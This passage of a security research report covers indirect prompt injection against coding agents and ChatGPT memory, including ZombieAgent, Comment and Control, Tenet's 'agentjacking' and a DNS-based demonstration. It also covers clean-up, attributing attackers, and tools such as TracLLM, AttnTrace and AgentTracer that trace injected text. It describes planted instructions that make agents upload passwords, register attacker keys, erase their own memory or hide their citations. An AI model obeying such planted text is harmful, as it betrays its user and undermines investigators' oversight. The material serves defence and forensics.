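Defenders can still target one weak point, the companies that answer queries about blockchain data. Both groups' malware used these companies instead of connecting to the blockchain directly, and the companies can block requests or suspend accounts. Kojusner and colleagues report that some acted quickly when Google contacted them, while several others had not responded. The North Korean malware queried several of these services at once, probably in case one failed. Fuller and colleagues identified 2,200 older malware samples with blockchain dead drops, and 1,194 of them had a backup service for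 reading the dead drops.

A company whose developers do not work with cryptocurrency can also block these services on its own network. This would protect coding agents as well as people, and it does not depend on anyone else's cooperation.

### Cleaning infected machines from a distance

Even a successful takedown usually leaves the malware on its victims' computers. If its operators find another way to reach it, they can send it an update and regain control. *Hitchhiking Vaccine*, a paper Zhang, Yao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, examines whether defenders could use the malware's own update mechanism to clean those machines.

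Their tool, ECHO, analyses how a malware sample installs updates, then produces an update that disables the malware. Some of these updates only warn the user, while others uninstall the malware. ECHO could produce a working remedy for 523 of 702 Android samples, or about 75%. According to Georgia Tech, this could shorten a clean-up from days or weeks to a few minutes. The researchers intend it for use only after defenders get legal permission, because it changes software on other people's devices.

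ECHO is a poor model for dealing with hijacked agents. It works because a malicious program installs updates predictably, and removing that program doesn't harm the owner. A hijacked agent is the user's own tool, with access to the user's files, and it may misread whatever it receives. Text sent to it by a well-meaning stranger would be another prompt injection. People who already have legitimate control of the agent or the computer should therefore do the clean-up.

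### Who can act against an attack on an agent?

Responsibility is more divided with coding agents than with ordinary malware, because more companies take part in each session.

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The content's host, such as GitHub, or a domain's registrar | Delete the page, close the account or suspend the domain | Copies elsewhere, and anything an agent has already saved or run |
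| The package registry, such as npm | Withdraw the package | Computers that have already installed it |
| The agent's vendor | Fix software flaws and restrict what the agent may do by default | Users who do not update, and malware that runs outside the agent |
| The model provider | Train the model to resist the attack, or filter what it reads | Fetched code that the model never reads |
| The user's organisation | Block the address, stop the agent, clean the computer and replace passwords | The attacker's content, and other victims |

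One company may have two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude Code and the models behind it.

Who can remove the content depends on where each part of the attack is stored. When ChatGPT fetched instructions from GitHub issues in 2024, GitHub could have cut off the channel by deleting the issues. In Comment and Control, the planted text was on the victim's own project, so its owners could delete it themselves, but the attacker could post again. The false error reports in Tenet's "agentjacking" attack were in the victim's own Sentry account, where the attacker could likewise replace any that were deleted. Deletion is a weak defence wherever strangers can freely add new text, and the owners would do better to restrict what the agent may do after reading it.

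In the 0DIN demonstration, the evidence was split between the project's host and the company that ran the DNS server. A report to either would need to include both the setup script and the DNS record and explain how they work together. Removing the DNS record would be more urgent, but the attacker could then edit the script to use another record, so the project's host would have to act too.

Model providers have less power to stop these attacks than OpenAI had with SesameOp, which used an account that apparently belonged to the attackers. A hijacked coding agent normally runs on the victim's account. Suspending that account might stop the immediate damage, but it would also cut off a paying customer and leave the attacker's content online, where it could still affect others.

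### What counts as proof when the evidence is prose?

In the Zusy case, the proof of abuse was that a specific program read a specific account's post and used it to configure a miner. Anyone with the sample could repeat the analysis and get the same result. When the later stage is a page of instructions, the harm depends on whether a model follows them, which may change from one run to the next.

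Besides the page, a convincing report should therefore include the full text as the agent received it, the time of the visit, the planted text that sent the agent there and a record of what the agent did next. The reporter should also name the model, its version and the agent's settings, because a reviewer who uses another model may see no attack.

Repeated tests can show that the text caused the harm. Suppose an investigator gives an agent the same task in an isolated environment, 20 times with the suspicious passage on the page and 20 times without it. The agent uploads a password file in six of the runs with the passage and in none of the runs without it. If the passage had no effect, all six uploads would occur in the runs with the passage only about 1% of the time. The passage is very probably responsible, even though the agent ignored it in most of the runs that included it.

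A reviewer who tests the page only once could easily miss this. If an agent obeys a page 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of showing nothing, while 20 independent tests have about an 88% chance of showing the attack at least once. WebNIC made a similar mistake with Detour Dog when it treated a usually inactive server as harmless. GitHub, too, first closed Aonan Guan's report on Comment and Control because it could not reproduce the attack.

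Even solid proof that agents obey a page doesn't show that its author meant harm. Site operators wrote most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web archive data, often just to keep automated systems away. Security researchers publish examples of prompt injection, and ordinary software projects contain instruction files for coding agents. A host that deleted every page with instructions for an AI system would remove a lot of legitimate material.

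Signs that identify malicious accounts may also stop working. Georgia Tech's Marsea study compared 13 GitHub repositories and found that the introductory file averaged 91 lines in the honest ones and one line in the malicious ones. Malware doesn't need an introductory file, but an attacker who wants to mislead a coding agent has good reason to write a full and convincing one, because the agent looks there for guidance.

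Other evidence will often be more persuasive than the page's wording. If a page tells agents to install a package, an analyst can run the package in isolation and prove that it is malicious through conventional malware analysis. This worked for function-color, which npm no longer offered after Forever Security's report. If the page sends data to a server that investigators have already linked to thefts, the host can check that link. The hardest case is a page that has the agent use only its own tools and an ordinary-looking destination. The reporter can then offer little beyond the agent's records and repeated tests, and the host may reasonably hesitate, as Steam did with much simpler evidence.

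### ZombieAgent and the central fix

When the content's host cannot help, the company that runs the AI system may be able to stop the attack for all its users. ZombieAgent, the attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, shows how useful such a fix can be and how long it can take.

In the version that used memory, the victim had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT once. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each message, even in new conversations. The saved instructions were to read an email from the attacker, so the later stage was in the victim's inbox, not on a website where it could be taken down. OpenAI had already restricted how ChatGPT could combine its memory with connected services such as Gmail, but the researchers found a gap in those restrictions.

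Radware's *ZombieAgent* says the company reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles security reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd asked for more details the same day. On 29 September, Radware supplied an improved version of the attack that worked every time. The next day, Bugcrowd confirmed that it could reproduce the problem and forwarded it to OpenAI. Four weeks later, Radware asked about progress, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December.

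The whole process took 81 days, but Bugcrowd confirmed the attack after four, so proving that it worked was not the main cause of the delay. The attack's 100% success rate probably helped, since a reviewer needed only one attempt to see it work. OpenAI may have needed the remaining 77 days to change how several features interact without breaking them, but Radware's timeline doesn't include a reason.

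Once the fix was ready, OpenAI could apply it on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. No takedown could have been as effective, because an attacker can send the same email from any number of addresses. Fixes take longer to reach coding agents that run on users' computers. After the Plugin4Shell disclosure, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released corrected versions within four days, but each user still had to update.

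A fix of this kind closes the route the attack used but does not necessarily undo what the attack has already done. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. Closing the route would leave that false history in place, and ChatGPT could keep relying on it without further contact from the attacker. Radware does not report whether OpenAI searched for memories that attackers had planted before December.

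### What remains after the content is gone

A takedown protects a developer who has not yet opened the project from the removed stage, but it may change very little for one whose agent has already fetched that stage. In the incident that Field Effect detected, AMOS Stealer reportedly took credentials less than two minutes after the first malicious download, far sooner than any of the providers in the Marsea study could have responded.

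Once an agent has started a program, removing the page it came from does not stop it. In the 0DIN demonstration, deleting the DNS record would have protected later victims but not closed the connection already open. The organisation has to find the program, stop it and remove anything that would restart it, as with any other malware. If the attacker may have had full access to the machine, reinstalling the system is safer than looking for individual files.

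A planted instruction can survive in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. If the instruction only points to a remote page, deleting the page makes it harmless unless the attacker regains the address, for example by registering an abandoned account name. If the file contains the complete instruction, deleting the page has no effect. The file that Forever Security found also made Codex change settings for the whole computer, so deleting the file alone would not have been enough.

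Many projects keep their instruction files in Git, which records every change, so a developer can compare the current file with an older version and see exactly what someone added. But Git also spreads the problem, because everyone who copied the project while it was infected has the planted text too. CodingEagles found harmful code in at least eight projects after the attack on its agent, and correcting one would not have corrected the others.

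Notes saved in an agent's memory are harder to check, since the agent writes them itself and may keep no earlier version. The planted text may also be a plausible sentence about how the user likes to work. A person should read the notes outside the agent, or delete them all if nobody can tell which ones are genuine. Asking the affected agent to clean its own memory would be unwise, because it would have to read the attacker's instruction again. ChatGPT's memories are stored on OpenAI's servers, so reinstalling the operating system on the user's computer would not remove them.

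Stolen passwords and access keys remain useful to the attacker until someone replaces them. They should be replaced on a clean machine, or the attacker may collect the new ones too. An attacker with a developer's GitHub token may also have changed other projects, which then need the same inspection.

Investigators should save the remote page, the agent's records and the planted files before anyone deletes the page. Otherwise the takedown can destroy evidence that would explain what the agent did. The host could also replace the page with a blank one and record which computers keep returning to it, much as Shadowserver learned which websites Detour Dog had infected. That list would need checking, because people and search engines visit web pages too. When an agent uses its provider's web tool, the host would see the provider's server instead of the victim's computer, so only the provider could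 identify who was affected.

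## Can the attacker be identified?

The records used to reconstruct what a hijacked agent did may also help identify the attacker. Investigators have to answer several questions in turn, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which text caused the action? | The agent's records and a copy of the fetched page | Who put the text there |
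| Which account published the text? | The host's records and the project's history | Who controlled the account |
| Who was behind the account? | Links to earlier attacks, the attacker's mistakes, payment and sign-in records | Who, if anyone, gave the orders |

An investigator can prove that a GitHub comment made an agent upload a password file, and GitHub can confirm which account posted it, but the investigator may still have no suspect. The attacker may have opened the account with a throwaway email address or stolen it from an honest developer. The investigator has to establish which comment caused the upload, which account posted it, and who controlled that account. If they are 90% sure of each answer, given the ones before it, they can be only about 73% sure of all three.

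### How Secureworks traced Drokbk

Investigators usually trace malware by looking for what its operators reuse. Two programs may share unusual code, contact the same server or present the same certificate, and their operators may have habits such as favouring a particular folder. Any one match could be a coincidence, so investigators look for several that point to the same group.

Legitimate services remove some of these links, but investigators can still use others. For example, the Drokbk malware found its control server's address on GitHub, yet Secureworks' *Drokbk Malware Uses GitHub as Dead Drop Resolver* attributes it to "Cluster B", a subgroup of COBALT MIRAGE, a hacking group sponsored by the Iranian government.

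Secureworks saw early signs of Drokbk in February 2022, during an intrusion into a US local government network. It had no copy of the malware from that incident but later found samples on VirusTotal. The best evidence linking Drokbk to Cluster B came from an intrusion that another organisation described in March, in which the malware had contacted a control server whose domain Secureworks already associated with the cluster.

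The samples also led to a GitHub account, where a text file contained the addresses of more control servers. The servers' domain names and URL structure resembled those in other Cluster B attacks. During installation, Drokbk briefly stored a file in a folder that Cluster B favoured for several of its tools.

The shared domain is stronger evidence than the folder, because another group would need access to the server behind the domain, while anyone can save a file in the same folder. The same reasoning applies to remote access tools. COBALT MIRAGE's other subgroup, Cluster A, uses its own modified version of a public tool, and Cluster B prefers the original. Finding the modified version would point towards Cluster A, but finding the original would prove little because anyone can get it.

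The main evidence from GitHub was the file's public history, which began on 9 June 2022 and showed several changes of server up to 13 July. The account's username did not identify anyone. Secureworks could link the account to Cluster B because the attackers still ran their own control servers. If the attackers had used GitHub as a full command channel, Secureworks would have had no such servers to compare.

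Secureworks treats the final step, linking COBALT MIRAGE to the Iranian government, as already established and offers no evidence for it. Any mistake in the earlier work on that link would carry over to the attribution of Drokbk.

### Detour Dog's tracking identifiers

Infoblox had less evidence when it investigated Detour Dog, the attacker who controlled tens of thousands of infected websites through DNS. Many of the attacker's domains were behind Cloudflare, which hides a server's real address. The most useful evidence came from the attacker's business arrangements.

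Detour Dog sent visitors from infected sites to advertising networks, which pay affiliates for traffic. A network gives each affiliate an identifier, and affiliates can add their own labels to track their campaigns. Detour Dog made up its own labels and kept them when it changed networks.

In November 2024, the Los Pollos network suspended part of its business, shortly after researchers reported that Russian disinformation campaigns were using it. Detour Dog began moving its traffic elsewhere. For a few days, the infected sites sent visitors through a second network, Help TDS, and then to Los Pollos. The links they used contained one of Detour Dog's labels and a Los Pollos affiliate identifier that Infoblox had not previously connected with the attacker. On 20 November, the same label appeared in links to a third network, Monetizer.

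The newly exposed affiliate identifier had been in use since February 2020, three and a half years before Infoblox began tracking the malware. Infoblox reconstructed more than five years of activity by following it and similar identifiers through public scans of websites. An attacker can change a domain within hours, as Detour Dog did after the first takeover, but an affiliate who changes identifiers may lose credit for the traffic.

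Infoblox still could not name anyone. It does not know whether Detour Dog runs its own campaigns or provides a service to other criminals, though it thinks a separate group operates Strela Stealer, the malware that the infected sites helped to spread. It also found a smaller set of very similar control domains that it could not definitively tie to Detour Dog. The advertising networks presumably know where they sent the money, and the registrar that declined to suspend the attacker's domain had a customer on file, but outsiders cannot see either record.

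### What is left to trace on a coding agent

An attack that uses fetched instructions may leave no program to analyse and no control server to compare with those used in earlier attacks. The wording of the instructions could show personal habits, such as a recurring spelling mistake, but the attacker can have a language model rewrite them in seconds.

The agent also acts under its user's identity. If a hijacked agent posts stolen data on GitHub, the public record shows the victim's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) states that there is no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the person or organisation that deployed it. It proposes feeding the agent a unique value as a tracer when an AI company hosts the agent's model. If the agent was hijacked, a successful trace would lead to the victim, who could then be warned, but it would not identify the attacker.

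However, an attacker who reuses a destination for stolen data or a page of instructions links the attacks together, much as Detour Dog's labels did.

When a prompt injection fetches code, investigators have more of the usual evidence about the attacker. Forever Security never learned how the planted file reached its customer's Downloads folder, but the file named a specific package. According to David, that package belonged to a malware campaign called MALFEX, which the security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx had already documented.

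This evidence is more informative about the package than about the file's author, because anyone can write a file that names a package in a public registry. The mismatch between the file's macOS tool and the campaign's Windows malware could mean that someone other than the malware's operators wrote the file, or only that the operators were careless.

### Finding the text that caused an action

A coding agent may have read hundreds of files, web pages and error messages by the time it does something harmful. One way to find the responsible text is to remove parts of this material and see whether the model becomes less likely to produce the same output.

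Testing every possible combination of passages would take far too long. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search by dividing the material into groups and measuring how much each group contributes to the output. It keeps the groups that contribute most, splits them in half and repeats the process until only single passages remain.

AttnTrace is a faster tool from some of the same researchers. It uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how strongly each input word influences each output word. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *AttnTrace* that simply averaging these weights works badly because most words in a malicious passage matter little, and several malicious passages can divide the model's attention. AttnTrace therefore counts only the highest weights in each passage and repeats the measurement on random selections of passages.

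PromptLocate searches for text that looks like an injected instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on product reviews, where each suspicious passage can be traced directly to a user account. They split a planted instruction across three consecutive reviews. An ordinary detector that checked the reviews one at a time missed 69% or 82% of the malicious ones, depending on the attack. PromptLocate did much better because it also checked them in groups.

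The fourth tool, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), works from an agent's log. It starts with one suspicious action and works backwards through the steps that led to it, searching for those that the user's request did not justify.

| Tool | Test | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Instructions planted in documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words | 94–98% of the passages it picked were malicious; it found 77–84% of all malicious passages | 6–11 minutes |
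| AttnTrace | The same documents | 96–99% of the passages it picked were malicious; it found 78–85% of all malicious passages | 19–44 seconds |
| PromptLocate | Reviews of 30 products, with seven honest and three malicious reviews each | It missed 2–4% of the malicious reviews and wrongly picked at most 1% of the honest ones | About 11 seconds in its main tests |
| AgentTracer | 600 successful attacks, traced in a log with 9,000 normal tool calls | It found the exact entry point in 94% of attacks | Not given |

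TracLLM and AttnTrace missed some malicious passages mainly because each could pick only five, and the documents contained about six on average. Removing the passages TracLLM picked usually stopped the attack. In a test with three planted instructions per document, this cut the attack success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less.

These results come from fairly simple attacks. In the document tests, the planted instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer, so the output closely matched the text that caused it. A coding agent, by contrast, might upload a file because of a vague suggestion it read an hour earlier. However, TracLLM also worked on a healthcare agent whose memory contained poisoned entries, finding at least 98% of them.

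Another difficulty is that developers of commercial models do not publish the attention weights. AttnTrace therefore uses a small open model as a stand-in. With three planted instructions per document, it found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers. But this method can identify only the passages that would have influenced the open model, and the open and commercial models may differ more on a complicated task.

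Asking the model which passages influenced it is less reliable. Wang, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o cite the passages behind its answers, and 63–83% of the passages it cited were malicious. When the attacker's text also included an instruction not to cite it, that share fell to 44–57%. An investigator should therefore not rely on a hijacked agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

PromptLocate depends on a detector, so it will usually miss any attack that the detector misses. It may also do badly on long documents. AttnTrace reports that, in tests on long documents, about 93% of the text PromptLocate marked was harmless. The paper suggests that the detector may not have been trained on text that long.

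### Several causes for one action

A staged attack may not come from a single text. For example, a project's notes might direct an agent to a web page that contains an instruction to upload a file. An investigator who stops at the page will miss the planted text in the notes, which could send the next user's agent to a replacement page.

The answer can also depend on which question the investigator asks. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles reservations. One part of its history explains why it chose a tool, and another explains where it got the reservation number. In a data theft, an investigator might likewise need to ask separately why the agent sent the data and where it found the destination.

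AttnTrace has some ability to find causes that work together. When an attacker split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a document, AttnTrace found 77–87% of the pieces when it selected five passages and 88–98% when it selected ten. Selecting ten also brought in more harmless passages, so a person would have to check the results.

AgentTracer is designed for longer chains. In one example, a user asks an agent to download a program and upload it to GitHub. Text on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key before doing the user's task and erase its working memory afterward. An auditor who noticed only the erased memory could use the chain AgentTracer reconstructs to find and cancel the key, which would matter more than identifying the attacker.

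Yao and colleagues also gave the same kind of log directly to Codex and OpenClaw and asked them to trace 100 attacks. Codex found the correct entry point in 70% of cases and OpenClaw in 69%, compared with 94% for AgentTracer and 40% for NeuroTaint, the tool for following data through a model.

AgentTracer needs records of the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When the researchers replaced the links it draws from those records with time order alone, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. It also needs someone to notice a suspicious action first. In a trial on 45 attacks that began in an earlier session, it found the entry point more than 85% of the time, but the researchers considered the sample too small to generalize from.

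None of these tools can trace what fetched code does after the agent starts it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining AgentTracer with tools that record what programs do on the computer.

### What an agent's log has to contain

Even a long log may lack the record that connects an action to its source. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with 64 actions of an agent in a simulated bank. The agent cited its sources with short labels. The researchers asked two AI models to identify the sources, sometimes without the table that matched each label to a record.

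Twenty-eight cases could not be answered without the table. Claude Sonnet, one of the two models, still named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22. Such correct guesses are dangerous for an investigator because they look like findings. The complete log would have confirmed them, but the available evidence did not support them, and the same method produced four wrong answers. Both models did better when given the table.

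*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's records should link each action to the retrieved material that led to it. It proposes records that reveal any later tampering, which would be useful after an attack like the one in AgentTracer's example, where the agent erased its own memory.

Running the agent again cannot fully replace a missing record, because repeated runs can show that a page tends to cause theft but not that it caused the theft under investigation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) cites research that treats the unpredictability of models as a fundamental limit on reconstruction.

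### From the text to an account

Once investigators know which text caused the action, the text's host may be able to identify the account that published it. How much this helps depends on where the attacker put the text.

In Comment and Control, the instructions were in GitHub issues and pull requests, which show the username of whoever posted them. GitHub may also have the account's email address and a record of where its owner signed in from. The false error reports in Tenet's "agentjacking" attack would be harder to trace, because the sender needs only the application's public credential, not an account. Sentry might still have the sender's network address.

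An account can also point to the wrong person. When attackers took over the repositories behind 925 agent skills, an investigator who looked up the publisher of a malicious update could have identified the original developer instead of the attacker. A new sign-in location or a recent change of ownership might reveal the takeover, but usually only the host can see the sign-in records.

Hosts therefore have some of the best evidence in these cases, while outside researchers can use only what is public. An ordinary web page has no public history like the one used to date the Drokbk campaign, so if nobody saved a copy, even the text may be lost.

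### What AI companies' records have shown

AI companies also keep records of how people use their models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The number of people involved is unknown, because one person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

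The company's records sometimes support a more specific conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an attacker it calls GTG-20006, who used AI to automate attacks on Ukrainian and European military, diplomatic and defence targets. Anthropic reported that one operator spoke Russian and used a particular online handle. It called its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", which is Microsoft's name for APT29, the group behind HAMMERTOSS.

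That wording is careful. The company's own evidence seems to cover the operator's language, methods and choice of targets, but the link to a named group also depends on other people's work. Secureworks similarly relied on earlier research for COBALT MIRAGE. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also uses cautious wording, describing one influence operation as of "likely" Russian origin and a network of scammers as "apparently" in Cambodia.

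One company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI found that an influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, so investigators may need records from several firms.

Some of an attacker's activity may not be visible to any AI company. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system also ran on models installed on its operators' own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Anthropic would have no record of what the operators did with those models.

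The people Anthropic and OpenAI investigated were using the companies' models themselves, so their requests were in the companies' records. In indirect prompt injection, someone who plants text on a website doesn't need an account with the company behind the agent. That company's logs would contain the victim's requests, the planted text and the agent's replies, which could show what caused the attack but not who planted the text.

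A provider could still search its logs for the same text or destination in other customers' sessions and so find more victims. The attacker may also have tested the text on their own agent before publishing it. If that agent used the same provider, the logs might contain an earlier draft linked to an account with payment details. None of the threat reports above describes a case where this worked, and an attacker could avoid the risk by testing on a model that runs on their own computer.

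### Missing records and copied attacks

Most of this evidence eventually disappears. The Marsea study found that malicious content may be online for months before the related malware is discovered. If a host deletes its sign-in records after 90 days, the record of who opened the account behind that content will usually be gone before an investigation starts.

Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, also note that developers often leave detailed logging off because it slows the software down or threatens users' privacy. Developers may also not know in advance which details an investigator will need. In one incident the paper examines, the available log suggested that someone had tampered with the agent's collection of documents, but it still left 1,518 places in the program where the malicious text could have entered.

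Searching a provider's logs for drafts of planted text would expose many innocent people's sessions, and a security researcher's warning about an attack might use almost the same words as the attacker's draft. Limiting the search to an exact web address or package name would expose fewer sessions but miss drafts that did not yet include it.

Two closely matching attacks may still have different authors. Researchers publish demonstrations so that others can defend against them, but an attacker can copy the method or the wording. If a criminal reused the DNS arrangement from the 0DIN demonstration, the similarity would show only that the criminal might have read Hall and Engelbrecht's article. Malware investigators have the same problem with public tools such as Sliver.

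Unpublished details are better evidence. Two attacks that send data to the same private server are probably connected, even if their instructions have no words in common. Once a security company publishes that server's address, other attackers can put it in their own planted text to mislead investigators. The address is then much weaker evidence, unless the investigator can show that someone was still collecting data there.
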